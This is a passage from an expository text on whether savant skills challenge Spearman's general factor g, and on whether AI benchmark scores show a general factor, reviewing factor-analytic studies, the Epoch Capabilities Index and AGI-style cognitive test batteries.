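The premise also assumes that the person's IQ is low. Michelle Dawson and colleagues argued in 2007 that the usual tests underestimate autistic people's intelligence. A person's score can depend heavily on the test. Peter's IQ was 108 on the largely nonverbal Raven's test but only 78 on a vocabulary test. Even within the Wechsler battery, his scores were equivalent to 70 for vocabulary, 65 for comprehension and 100 for block design. He could calculate square roots but couldn't understand arithmetic problems set in everyday situations.

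Peter would be a striking case of skill without general ability if his IQ were 78, but with an IQ of 108 he would have about average reasoning ability and be very good at one kind of calculation, which no theory of g rules out. Neither number is simply his true intelligence. Picking the highest score from several tests tends to overestimate a person's intelligence.

M.A. may be a similar case. He did not speak, which would lower his score on any verbal test. Anderson and colleagues also measured his inspection time, the shortest time a person needs to see a simple display to judge it accurately. He was far quicker than they expected from his IQ. In Mike Anderson's theory of intelligence, g reflects the speed of a basic mental process, so M.A. may have had normal or even high g in Anderson's sense despite his low IQ.

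Underestimation can't account for every savant, though. *The idiot savant* reports early reaction-time results from a group of hospital patients with savant skills, who were about as slow as people with low IQs usually are. Judging by both IQ and speed, some savants therefore do seem to have low general ability, so the first premise still holds if it is limited to them.

### What it means for g to govern a skill

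The second premise holds only if "governed" means that general ability determines how good every skill can be. Spearman claimed less than that, because he also allowed for abilities specific to each test, and a very high specific ability can make up for low general ability.

The likelihood of this depends on the skill's loading on g. If a person's general ability corresponds to an IQ of 60, it is 2.67 standard deviations below the mean. For a skill with a loading of 0.4, that person's expected score is 0.4 × 2.67, or 1.07, standard deviations below the mean, equivalent to 84. The part of the score that doesn't depend on g has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or 0.92. For the person to score 130, two standard deviations above the mean, that part must be 3.07/0.92, or about 3.3, of its own standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, one such person in 2,400 would score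 that high.

| Skill's loading on g | Expected score at an IQ of 60 | Chance of scoring 130 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 92 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.4 | 84 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 0.65 | 74 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.8 | 68 | 1 in 360 billion |

Spearman's theory allows for savants in skills that depend only weakly on general intelligence (g), but practically rules them out in skills that depend on it strongly. Music is an awkward case because his 1904 table implied that musical ability has a correlation of about 0.65 with g. If that held for the whole population, there would be almost no musicians with an IQ of 60 and a talent in the top few per cent. But many musical savants have been documented, and they are much stronger evidence than his estimate, which came from 22 schoolboys. The correlation is therefore probably either lower overall or weaker among people with very low IQs.

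The bell-curve calculation also leaves out autism. It gives two people with the same IQ the same chance of an outstanding skill, even if only one of them is autistic, but savant skills seem to be much more common among autistic people. Something beyond ordinary variation in specific abilities must be involved, and the explanations above are attempts to identify it.

### Exceptions and population correlations

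A common defence of g is that it describes differences across a population, where a few exceptions hardly matter. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a general ability 2.67 standard deviations below the mean and a drawing ability 2 standard deviations above it. Including these people would lower the correlation between general ability and drawing by less than 0.01. Researchers could find strong positive correlations among mental tests even in a population with many more savants than any survey has reported.

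But this defence limits what g can explain. If g is only a pattern across people, a psychologist can't also treat it as a capacity that each person uses for every task. Howe's argument is effective against the claim that g is such a capacity, but it doesn't affect the claim that g is a pattern across people.

Another defence is that intelligence tests don't measure most savant skills, such as Lemke's piano playing, so these skills can't conflict with the correlations from which psychologists derive g. This is true, but it means that g covers only the kinds of tasks in those tests, which is a narrower range than the "all intellectual activities" Spearman had in mind.

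### Whether better savants have higher IQs

General ability could still affect how good a savant becomes. O'Connor found that, among ten calendar calculators with IQs from 50 to 97, those with higher IQs were more accurate and knew more of the calendar's regularities. In the 1986 experiments, savants with higher IQs could also answer over a longer range of years. *From High Intellectual Potential to Asperger Syndrome* reports that Howlin and her colleagues found no special skills in anyone with a nonverbal IQ below 50.

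With ten people, the size of any such relationship is very uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The definition of a savant could also create a correlation. When researchers compare a skill only with the person's own overall ability, savants with higher IQs need more skill to qualify, so skill and IQ would correlate among savants even if they were unrelated in everyone else. This is less of a problem for calendar calculation, since most people can't do it at all and almost any competence stands out.

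Among savant artists, by contrast, those with lower nonverbal IQs tended to receive higher ratings from judges who didn't know who had made the drawings. Heavey thinks Anderson's theory can explain the difference. In that theory, calendar calculation uses a mental process whose speed depends on g, while art and music could depend on specialised perceptual systems that g doesn't limit. But if artistic skill were independent of g, we would expect no correlation between IQ and artistic quality, rather than a negative one. The negative correlation needs replication before anyone relies heavily on it.

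### Which claims about g survive

Savants show that one general ability does not set the level of every skill. M.A. and the best-documented musicians also show that someone with a low IQ can perform some complex mental tasks well, contrary to a common assumption. M.A. outpaced a mathematics graduate, which a psychologist who knew only his IQ would have had no reason to expect.

Savant skills are compatible with Spearman's two-part theory, provided that skills such as music and drawing have fairly low loadings on g. They also don't contradict the positive manifold or undermine the use of IQ to predict average results at school or work. But they don't establish Howe's view that human skills are independent in general, because a few extreme cases can't show how abilities are related in everyone else, and calendar skill itself seems to vary with IQ.

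The gap between autistic people's scores on Raven's and the Wechsler tests may be a more serious problem for g than savant skills. Intelligence tests mostly don't measure savant skills, but Raven's is one of the tests psychologists use most often to measure g. When someone's Raven's and Wechsler results differ widely, a single score depends heavily on which test the psychologist chose.

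## Whether AI benchmark scores share a general factor

Researchers look for a general factor in AI systems by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarises two early attempts that reached different answers. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word) on 27 tasks and found three factors. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found one general factor, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests.

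According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac's factor accounts for about 66% of the variance, above the 40–60% typical of test batteries given to people. Ilić and Gignac called it "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It also correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the usual measure of its size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that the dominant factor in both early studies mostly reflected model size.

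Nearly all later studies have also found a large general factor, but they differ on how many smaller factors come with it and on what the general factor is.

### One index for every model

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the correlations vary little by subject. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though Epoch AI's account of its method gives these two figures the other way round. Either way, a model's mathematics scores are a fairly good guide to its coding scores.

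This agreement is Epoch AI's reason for publishing a single composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles item response theory (IRT). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score is 73% when α(C − D) is 1 and 88% when it is 2. The slope, α, measures how quickly scores rise as models improve. Fitting all the values together lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. Ho and colleagues needed this because they had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

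The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 140 means only that a model is halfway between them.

The index can't show that a general factor exists, because the method gives every model one number whatever the data look like. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model and say they chose it for simplicity. How well the number predicts actual scores is a better guide. On average, it accounted for 81% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25.

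Some of the errors were similar across models from the same developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160. For models with enough scores, these indices form a small ability profile.

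### The component that picks out Claude

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham looked for what remains after accounting for the general dimension. He ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it was close to a plain average.

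The median correlation of 0.73 would imply a share of about 75% rather than half. Burnham's choice of recent benchmarks probably narrowed the range of models, which lowers correlations. He also had to fill in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could have moved the share in either direction.

The second component was only about as large as random data might produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model carries out long tasks by operating software, and negative weights to some benchmarks of vision and advanced mathematics. When Burnham showed these weights to a colleague, the colleague identified the pattern as Claude. The five models highest on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including both GPT-4o-mini and the much more capable GPT-5. The component therefore doesn't just separate strong models from weak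 ones.

Burnham thinks the component reflects Anthropic's priorities, because the company has focused on coding and long software tasks. The errors that Ho and colleagues found fit this explanation, but they also come from Epoch AI's data, so they are not independent support.

### Thousands of open models

The largest studies use the Hugging Face leaderboard of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 of these models on 19 groups of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Scores on different groups had an average correlation of 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at 0.11.

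A first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, meaning the variance that the tests share. Kearns then built a model that included each system's size and rescaled the scores, stretching the differences near the top and bottom of each scale. In this model, two factors of similar importance replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36%. A version that rescaled the scores but ignored size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with size contributing little, so the split is not strong evidence that the general factor was size. The new factors could also correlate with each other, so a general factor may still underlie them, as it did Thurstone's primary abilities.

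In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed how more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard answered individual questions. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark. This structure predicted held-back answers modestly better, with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone. A structure with six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, had an error of 0.22 but fit the correlations worst.

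The general factor rose steadily with model size. Most of the benchmark-specific factors did not, though the one for MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of academic subjects, did. The specific factors depended more on how developers had trained their models. Training a model to follow instructions was associated with a large gain on the factor for instruction following and a loss on the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories.

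These results may help explain the negative correlation between MATH and MuSR that Sha and Zhao found in a subset of the same leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues estimated the effects of seven kinds of training or design, six of which had opposite-signed effects on the MATH and MuSR factors. Several of the estimates are imprecise, but the pattern supports Sha and Zhao's suggestion that training styles contributed to the correlation.

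However, the specific factors don't correspond neatly to the benchmarks' names. The more flexible structures still fitted well after Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random. Questions from different benchmarks evidently share features that neither the general factor nor the benchmark names capture.

### Zhu's twelve benchmarks

The company Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set of benchmarks on most leading models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the company's scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

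Zhu used the same company's leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, so the two studies are not independent. The data covered 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Four of the twelve are "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid work. In GDPval, for example, judges compare models' attempts at professional tasks, and in Terminal-Bench models work using a computer's command line. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure anything the academic benchmarks miss, and wrote down hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data.

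All the benchmarks correlated positively with one another, at 0.79 on average, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The rule Zhu had chosen in advance gave only one factor, so the analysis did not find a separate economic ability.

### How the rule decides the number of factors

Rules for choosing the number of factors usually start from eigenvalues. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures, in units where each test contributes 1, so the eigenvalues of twelve tests add up to 12. The common rules are these:

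- Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it captures more than one test's worth of variance.
- Parallel analysis keeps a factor if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would nearly always produce.
- The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) favours adding factors for as long as the better fit outweighs a penalty for complexity.

In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the parallel analysis threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below both Kaiser's threshold of 1 and the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57. Both rules therefore give one factor, but the BIC gives four for the same scores.

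Zhu also cites a 2026 study by Aviya Maimon and colleagues, who found eight factors using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the total variance explained. The counts so far look like this:

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a variance threshold | 8 |
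| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis or Kaiser's rule | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | BIC | 4 |

The number of factors kept depends on the number of models as well as the rule. Chance correlations are larger in small samples, so random data produce larger eigenvalues and parallel analysis becomes stricter. With Kearns's 4,395 models and 19 tests, random data would give a first eigenvalue of only about 1.1, so quite weak factors can pass. Kaiser's rule doesn't adjust for sample size, and if used alone on random numbers for 60 models and 44 tests, it would keep more than a dozen factors.

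Even a real second factor can fail these rules when the general factor is very large. Suppose twelve benchmarks fall into two groups of six. Benchmarks in the same group correlate at 0.8, and benchmarks in different groups at 0.7. The eigenvalues are then 9.2, 0.8 and ten values of 0.2. The second factor is real by construction, and its eigenvalue is four times as large as any below it, but Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both discard it. Adding more models wouldn't help, because the threshold in parallel analysis falls towards 1 as the sample grows, but never below it.

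Zhu's one-factor result is good evidence that one dimension dominates the scores, but much weaker evidence that the benchmarks have nothing else in common.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

In another test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. If one dimension were enough, the plain average of the eleven should predict the scores as well as several factors do. To keep the test fair, Zhu estimated the factors without the models whose scores they would predict.

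The average accounted for 77.1% of the variance in the missing economic scores, and three factors accounted for 80.8%. With each benchmark's variance scaled to 1, using three factors reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks. On the fourth, τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software tools in conversation, the interval included zero.

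This is compatible with finding only one factor. In the invented example with two groups, the average of eleven benchmarks predicts 72% of the variance in the twelfth, and weighting the two groups separately predicts 77%. That gain is about the size of Zhu's, and it comes from a second dimension that both rules discard.

The extra structure doesn't seem to be specifically economic. Using three factors improved predictions slightly more for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, than for the economic ones. When Zhu adjusted for release date and extracted three factors despite the rule, the economic benchmarks all loaded most strongly on the same factor. But so did a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge.

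The improvement also depends on the prediction method. The figures above come from ridge regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which sort the models into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits. With these methods, using three factors instead of the average increased the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18, respectively. Both methods were already less accurate than ridge regression when given only the average, and 96 models are few for such flexible methods. The ridge result is therefore more believable, but an effect this small needs to be replicated on another leaderboard.

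Another problem is that benchmarks closely related to the missing one stayed in the data. The two sets of Terminal-Bench tasks are similar, so a factor that gives extra weight to one will help to predict the other. This could improve the predictions even if no broader ability is involved. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it.

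### Release date and size

Mixing old models with new ones raises the correlations between benchmarks, so some of the general factor may reflect release date. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variance in the leading factor (R² = 0.505).

Zhu adjusted for this by predicting each benchmark's scores from release date and then analysing what was left over. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and each correlates at 0.7 with release date. Date alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Among models of the same age, the correlation would be (0.79 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.59, so date would explain much, but not all, of the original correlation.

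After the adjustment, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall or with one twice as large. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89, the fall was 24.1 points.

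The starting figure of 74.5% is uncertain too. With only one factor, its share of the common variance would always be 100%, so Zhu had to calculate the share from three factors. A first factor alone also predicted the missing economic benchmarks poorly, although it should behave much like a measure of general capability. It accounted for only 11% of the variance, against 77% for the plain average. Zhu notes that the method only weakly determines the direction of the leading factor in these data. Other reasonable ways of handling the scores gave the leading factor a share of over 90%. The first principal component's share of 79.4% is probably a better measure of how far one dimension dominates, and the fall to 59.6% is at most a rough sign that release date matters.

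Adjusting for release date also removes real progress, since later models have better training data and methods, and much of their advantage is presumably genuine. Parallel analysis still gave one factor after the adjustment, so models released at about the same time still seem to differ along a general dimension. This narrower result is more useful to someone choosing between current models.

Model size has a similar effect among open models. In Kearns's data, removing the part of each score that size could predict lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu couldn't do the same for most of the leading models, because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. For the 58 models with an estimate of training compute, adjusting for compute as well as date did not reduce the first factor's share further.

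Krakauer instead analysed separate periods. On a battery of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that newer models have become more specialised. The evidence for this is very weak, because the first period has eight models and the second has four. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would also produce a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance.

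### Near-copies and shared training

Many of the models on a leaderboard are closely related, whereas psychologists usually try to test unrelated people. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,272 open models from an earlier version of the Hugging Face leaderboard. Only about 2% came from the official accounts of major developers. The rest were variants that other people had made by training those models further or merging them, mostly from a small number of originals. Across all 4,272 models, the median correlation between scores on different subjects in MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge, was 0.916.

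Near-copies of models can make results look far more precise than they are, even when they don't raise the correlations. If a sample contained 400 copies of each of ten models, every correlation would be the same as for the ten models alone, but the sample would appear to contain 4,000 independent cases. If people copied some model families more than others, the results would also mainly describe those families. Hardy and colleagues allowed for this by including each model's contributor in their analysis. When they then ranked models by the general factor, the order was broadly similar to the leaderboard's (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

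Models from rival companies aren't fully independent either. Krakauer points out that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers aim at benchmarks they already know. A company that wants to advertise progress in mathematics, coding and science has a reason to work on all three before a release. Scores on the three would then rise together even if each subject needed its own data and team.

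### The deep and contingent readings

Burnham describes two ways to understand the general dimension. On the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that only look different, much like the common cause Spearman proposed for people. A developer who improves this ability improves performance on all of these tasks. On the "contingent" reading, a model has many separate abilities, and developers must improve each one through unrelated work. They do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

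Benchmark scores look much the same under the deep and contingent readings, since newer and better-funded models lead on nearly everything in both cases. But if the deep reading is right, a model with a high index should also do well on a task that no developer has worked on, whereas the contingent reading gives little reason to expect that.

Epoch AI gives examples that fit each reading. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Burnham counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's work on coding did not by itself make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if every skill improved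 together. He concedes that they might spend this money even if skills transferred well.

He proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, that models can't have seen in training, and checking whether it correlates with general capability. A strong correlation would favour the deep reading. It is hard to know what counts as unusual, because developers don't disclose everything in their training data. Researchers also tend to focus on new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, and that selection could weaken the correlation.

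Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to such a test by giving ten models puzzles adapted from psychological tests. The models' overall puzzle scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as the deep reading predicts. But scores on one set, a picture version of Raven's matrices, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, since an observed correlation of 0.09 in a sample that size is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7.

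Training experiments would be more informative than further correlations. A developer could train copies of one model on a single skill, such as coding, and measure whether unrelated skills improved more than in copies given the same amount of other training. Among these studies, Hardy and colleagues' comes closest to such an experiment, but it only compares existing models. Larger models did better in all areas, which the deep reading would predict, but this could also happen if larger models retain more of everything in their training data. Particular kinds of training were associated with gains on some specific factors and losses on others. This counts against the strict version of the deep reading, in which the general ability is the only thing a developer can change.

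## Testing AI systems with batteries made for people

Most AI benchmarks test academic knowledge, mathematics or coding, so the correlations between them show little about abilities that no benchmark covers. An alternative is to test an AI system on each of the abilities that psychologists have catalogued in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this using CHC theory. Kevin McGrew, who put that theory together, is one of the paper's co-authors.

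"A Definition of AGI" uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an AI system with at least the range of mental abilities, and the skill in each, of a well-educated adult. A system that meets this standard on every task scores 100%.

### From CHC theory to ten domains

The framework has ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points. Most correspond to a CHC broad ability. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is close to fluid reasoning, and general knowledge is close to comprehension-knowledge. Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities. In reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding what other people believe are worth two each, and planning and adapting to a changed rule are worth one each.

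Some tasks come from human test batteries, while others come from school exams or existing AI benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good benchmark score as necessary for a point but not sufficient. The standards vary a good deal:

- On Raven's matrices, a system below the human median gets nothing, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets one point, and one at the 90th or above gets two. The grader scores a verbal and a picture version separately.
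- The four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements) require an error rate of this kind below 5% on a set of short factual questions.
- The two points for visual reasoning require proficiency at every task, including scores above 80% on five separate benchmarks.
- Each of the ten points for speed goes to a system that is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult on that task.

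With thresholds like these, a system can have some ability and still score zero. A hallucination rate of 6% gets the same zero as a rate of 60%. The scores also have a ceiling. A system that could do original research in mathematics would get the same 10 points as one that could only pass the calculus and probability tests. The profile therefore hides differences among very strong skills, much as the SAT does for gifted students at the end of high school.

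A score of 100% is also harder to reach than the definition suggests. One way to earn the six points for science, social science and history is to get the top mark in two subjects in each area on Advanced Placement exams, which test American students on college-level material. Three more points are for generating images and short videos, which most adults could not do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this but regard the task as a reasonable proxy for imagination. They say 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the domains, not simply someone with a degree. They published scores only for AI models, so it is hard to know how far below 100% a typical graduate would score.

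### The GPT-4 and GPT-5 profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Every domain is out of 10.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
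| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Update a short list after several instructions | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number from two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a rotated shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech with noise in the background | 0 | 6 |
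| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from tasks with images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Scores in three domains did not change. In one of these, retrieval, both models could produce ideas quickly but scored zero for avoiding hallucinations.

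The zeros for memory storage depend on a strict testing rule. The grader presents information in one session and asks about it in another, with external tools switched off. Between the two, the system goes through what the paper calls 48 hours' or a week's worth of experiences. The system might then have to match names to faces, follow the plot of a short story, or apply a procedure that a user taught it under a particular name. From a list of 10 to 20 words, it should recall at least 90% and add few that were not on the list.

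These results date from October 2025. In August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table doesn't show whether the gaps in memory and vision have narrowed in models released in 2026.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a strength that makes up for a weakness and so hides it. Their main example involves the context window, the amount of text that a language model can process at once. A user can paste a whole software project into the window at the start of every session. The assistant then answers as though it remembered the project, although it has stored nothing. The authors count the window as working memory, so here working memory substitutes for long-term storage.

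They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and doesn't scale to work that builds up over days or weeks. They suggest that a genuine memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (its internal values) in response to experience.

Internet search is their other example. A model that looks up facts will hallucinate less, but the search hides that the model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training. Search also doesn't give the model a lasting record of its interactions with a user. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) similarly describes long contexts and external retrieval as ways to "fake persistence".

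That description is fair to the model on its own but less fair to the whole system that people use. Someone with amnesia who keeps a careful diary may never miss an appointment. A neurologist would still record the amnesia, even though an employer might care only about the appointments. The framework switches off tools to assess the model's own abilities, much as the neurologist assesses the person's memory without the diary. This approach is better suited to defining general intelligence than to choosing between products.

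A buyer would learn more from testing the system with its tools on, in conditions where the workaround should fail. For example, the buyer could use a history too long for the context window, or ask about a detail that nobody had reason to save at the time.

### The NeuroCognition tests

The framework's grades are coarse, and much of the grading depends on judgement. Haznitrama and colleagues instead adapted three established psychological tests into a benchmark called NeuroCognition, which is scored automatically and has text and picture versions. They ran it on ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

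- *Raven's matrices.* The picture version has 140 puzzles. The text version has 200 puzzles made of strings of characters, with rules such as a rising number of capital letters.
- *Spatial working memory.* The program hides a token in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes one at a time. Once found, the token moves to a box that has not yet held it. The easy version has 8 boxes and one token, the hard version 12 boxes and two tokens. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by the share of guesses without an avoidable mistake, such as reopening a box already found to be empty.
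- *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.* The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies. After five correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. Players score higher if they find each new rule in fewer guesses.

The models retain nothing between turns, so the program gave them a full record of their earlier moves. Eleven people played the last two games both with and without this record. The table shows their scores with the record, to make the comparison fairer. The human scores for the text version of Raven's come from nine people, and those for the picture version come from an earlier study.

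| Task | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raven's, text, multiple choice | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Raven's, pictures | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Spatial working memory, text, hard | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Spatial working memory, pictures, hard | 0.96 | 0.63 | Below 0.01 |

Both models beat the human average on the text version of Raven's but did far worse on the picture version. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, did best of the ten on pictures, solving 49%, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. The models did best on card sorting, where more of them reached the human range than on the other two tests.

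Spatial working memory is better evidence of a visual weakness than Raven's, because its box game is the same in text and in pictures. The Raven's puzzles follow different rules in the two versions, and people found the text ones much harder. Adding a text description to the pictures in the hard version of the box game raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. The description contained no new information about the boxes, so GPT-5's main difficulty seems to have been reading the picture.

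For some models, the picture score hardly measures memory. Claude Sonnet 4 used all 144 guesses in the hard picture version, and on average about 83 of them named boxes that did not exist. Another 44 were not valid answers. The task can't test a model's spatial working memory if the model can't read the grid or give coordinates correctly.

Scores also varied a lot between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three runs, so a single run would be a poor basis for an entry in the model's ability profile.

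Gemini 3 Pro came out after GPT-5 and scored higher on both picture tests, with 0.40 on Raven's and 0.79 on the hard box game. This hints that the visual gap was narrowing by the end of 2025, but the models come from different companies and the box-game scores varied between runs. NeuroCognition can't show whether the memory gap has narrowed, because it gives models the record they would otherwise have to remember.

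### Agreement with ordinary benchmarks

The models' overall NeuroCognition scores correlated closely with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks, but their scores on the picture version of Raven's did not. Haznitrama and colleagues also compared each of the three tests with a benchmark that should require the same ability.

| NeuroCognition test | Benchmark | Models | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
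| Raven's, pictures | ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 6 | 0.87 |
| Spatial working memory, text, hard | Questions about long passages | 10 | 0.43 |
| Card sorting, text, hard | Switching between tasks | 10 | 0.24 |

The correlation of 0.87 is not good evidence that picture Raven's measures visual reasoning, because it depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 when none of the other five models reached 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation would be about 0.65. The comparison also leaves out Qwen3-VL-235B, the best model on picture Raven's, because it had no ARC-AGI-2 score.

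The other two correlations are not statistically significant. Haznitrama and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much the tasks demand. An equally possible explanation is that two tests that draw on the same ability in people don't do so in models. Deciding between these explanations requires a way to check whether a test measures the same thing in both groups.

### Measurement invariance and digit span

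A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same level of an ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In the simplest model, a score depends on the ability like this:

score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

Full invariance requires the same intercept, loading and noise in both groups. A weaker version requires only the same loading.

Digit span is an example of a human test that can mismeasure a model's ability. Suppose the average adult can repeat seven digits, and each standard deviation of working memory adds one more. For people, then, score = 7 + 1 × ability, apart from noise. A text model has the whole list in its context window and can copy out 50 digits. Solving the equation for a score of 50 puts the model's working memory 43 standard deviations above the human mean, which is absurd. The digit count is correct, but the equation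 that converts it to ability holds only for people, who have to keep the list in mind.

The AGI framework has a similar problem, because its short lists evidently didn't reveal the working memory limit that mattered in practice. GPT-4 got full marks for textual working memory, yet Hendrycks and colleagues attribute its trouble with long documents partly to its "imprecise working memory."

When people played NeuroCognition's box game without a record of their moves, they averaged 0.90, and most of them blamed their mistakes on forgetting. With the record, they averaged 0.98. The game mainly tests how well people hold information in memory, a demand that the record removes for models. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that their version still tests the other part of working memory, using and updating information. This is plausible, but nearly everyone with the record gets close to full marks,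 so the scores barely distinguish people's abilities and are a poor scale for placing a model that scores 0.8.

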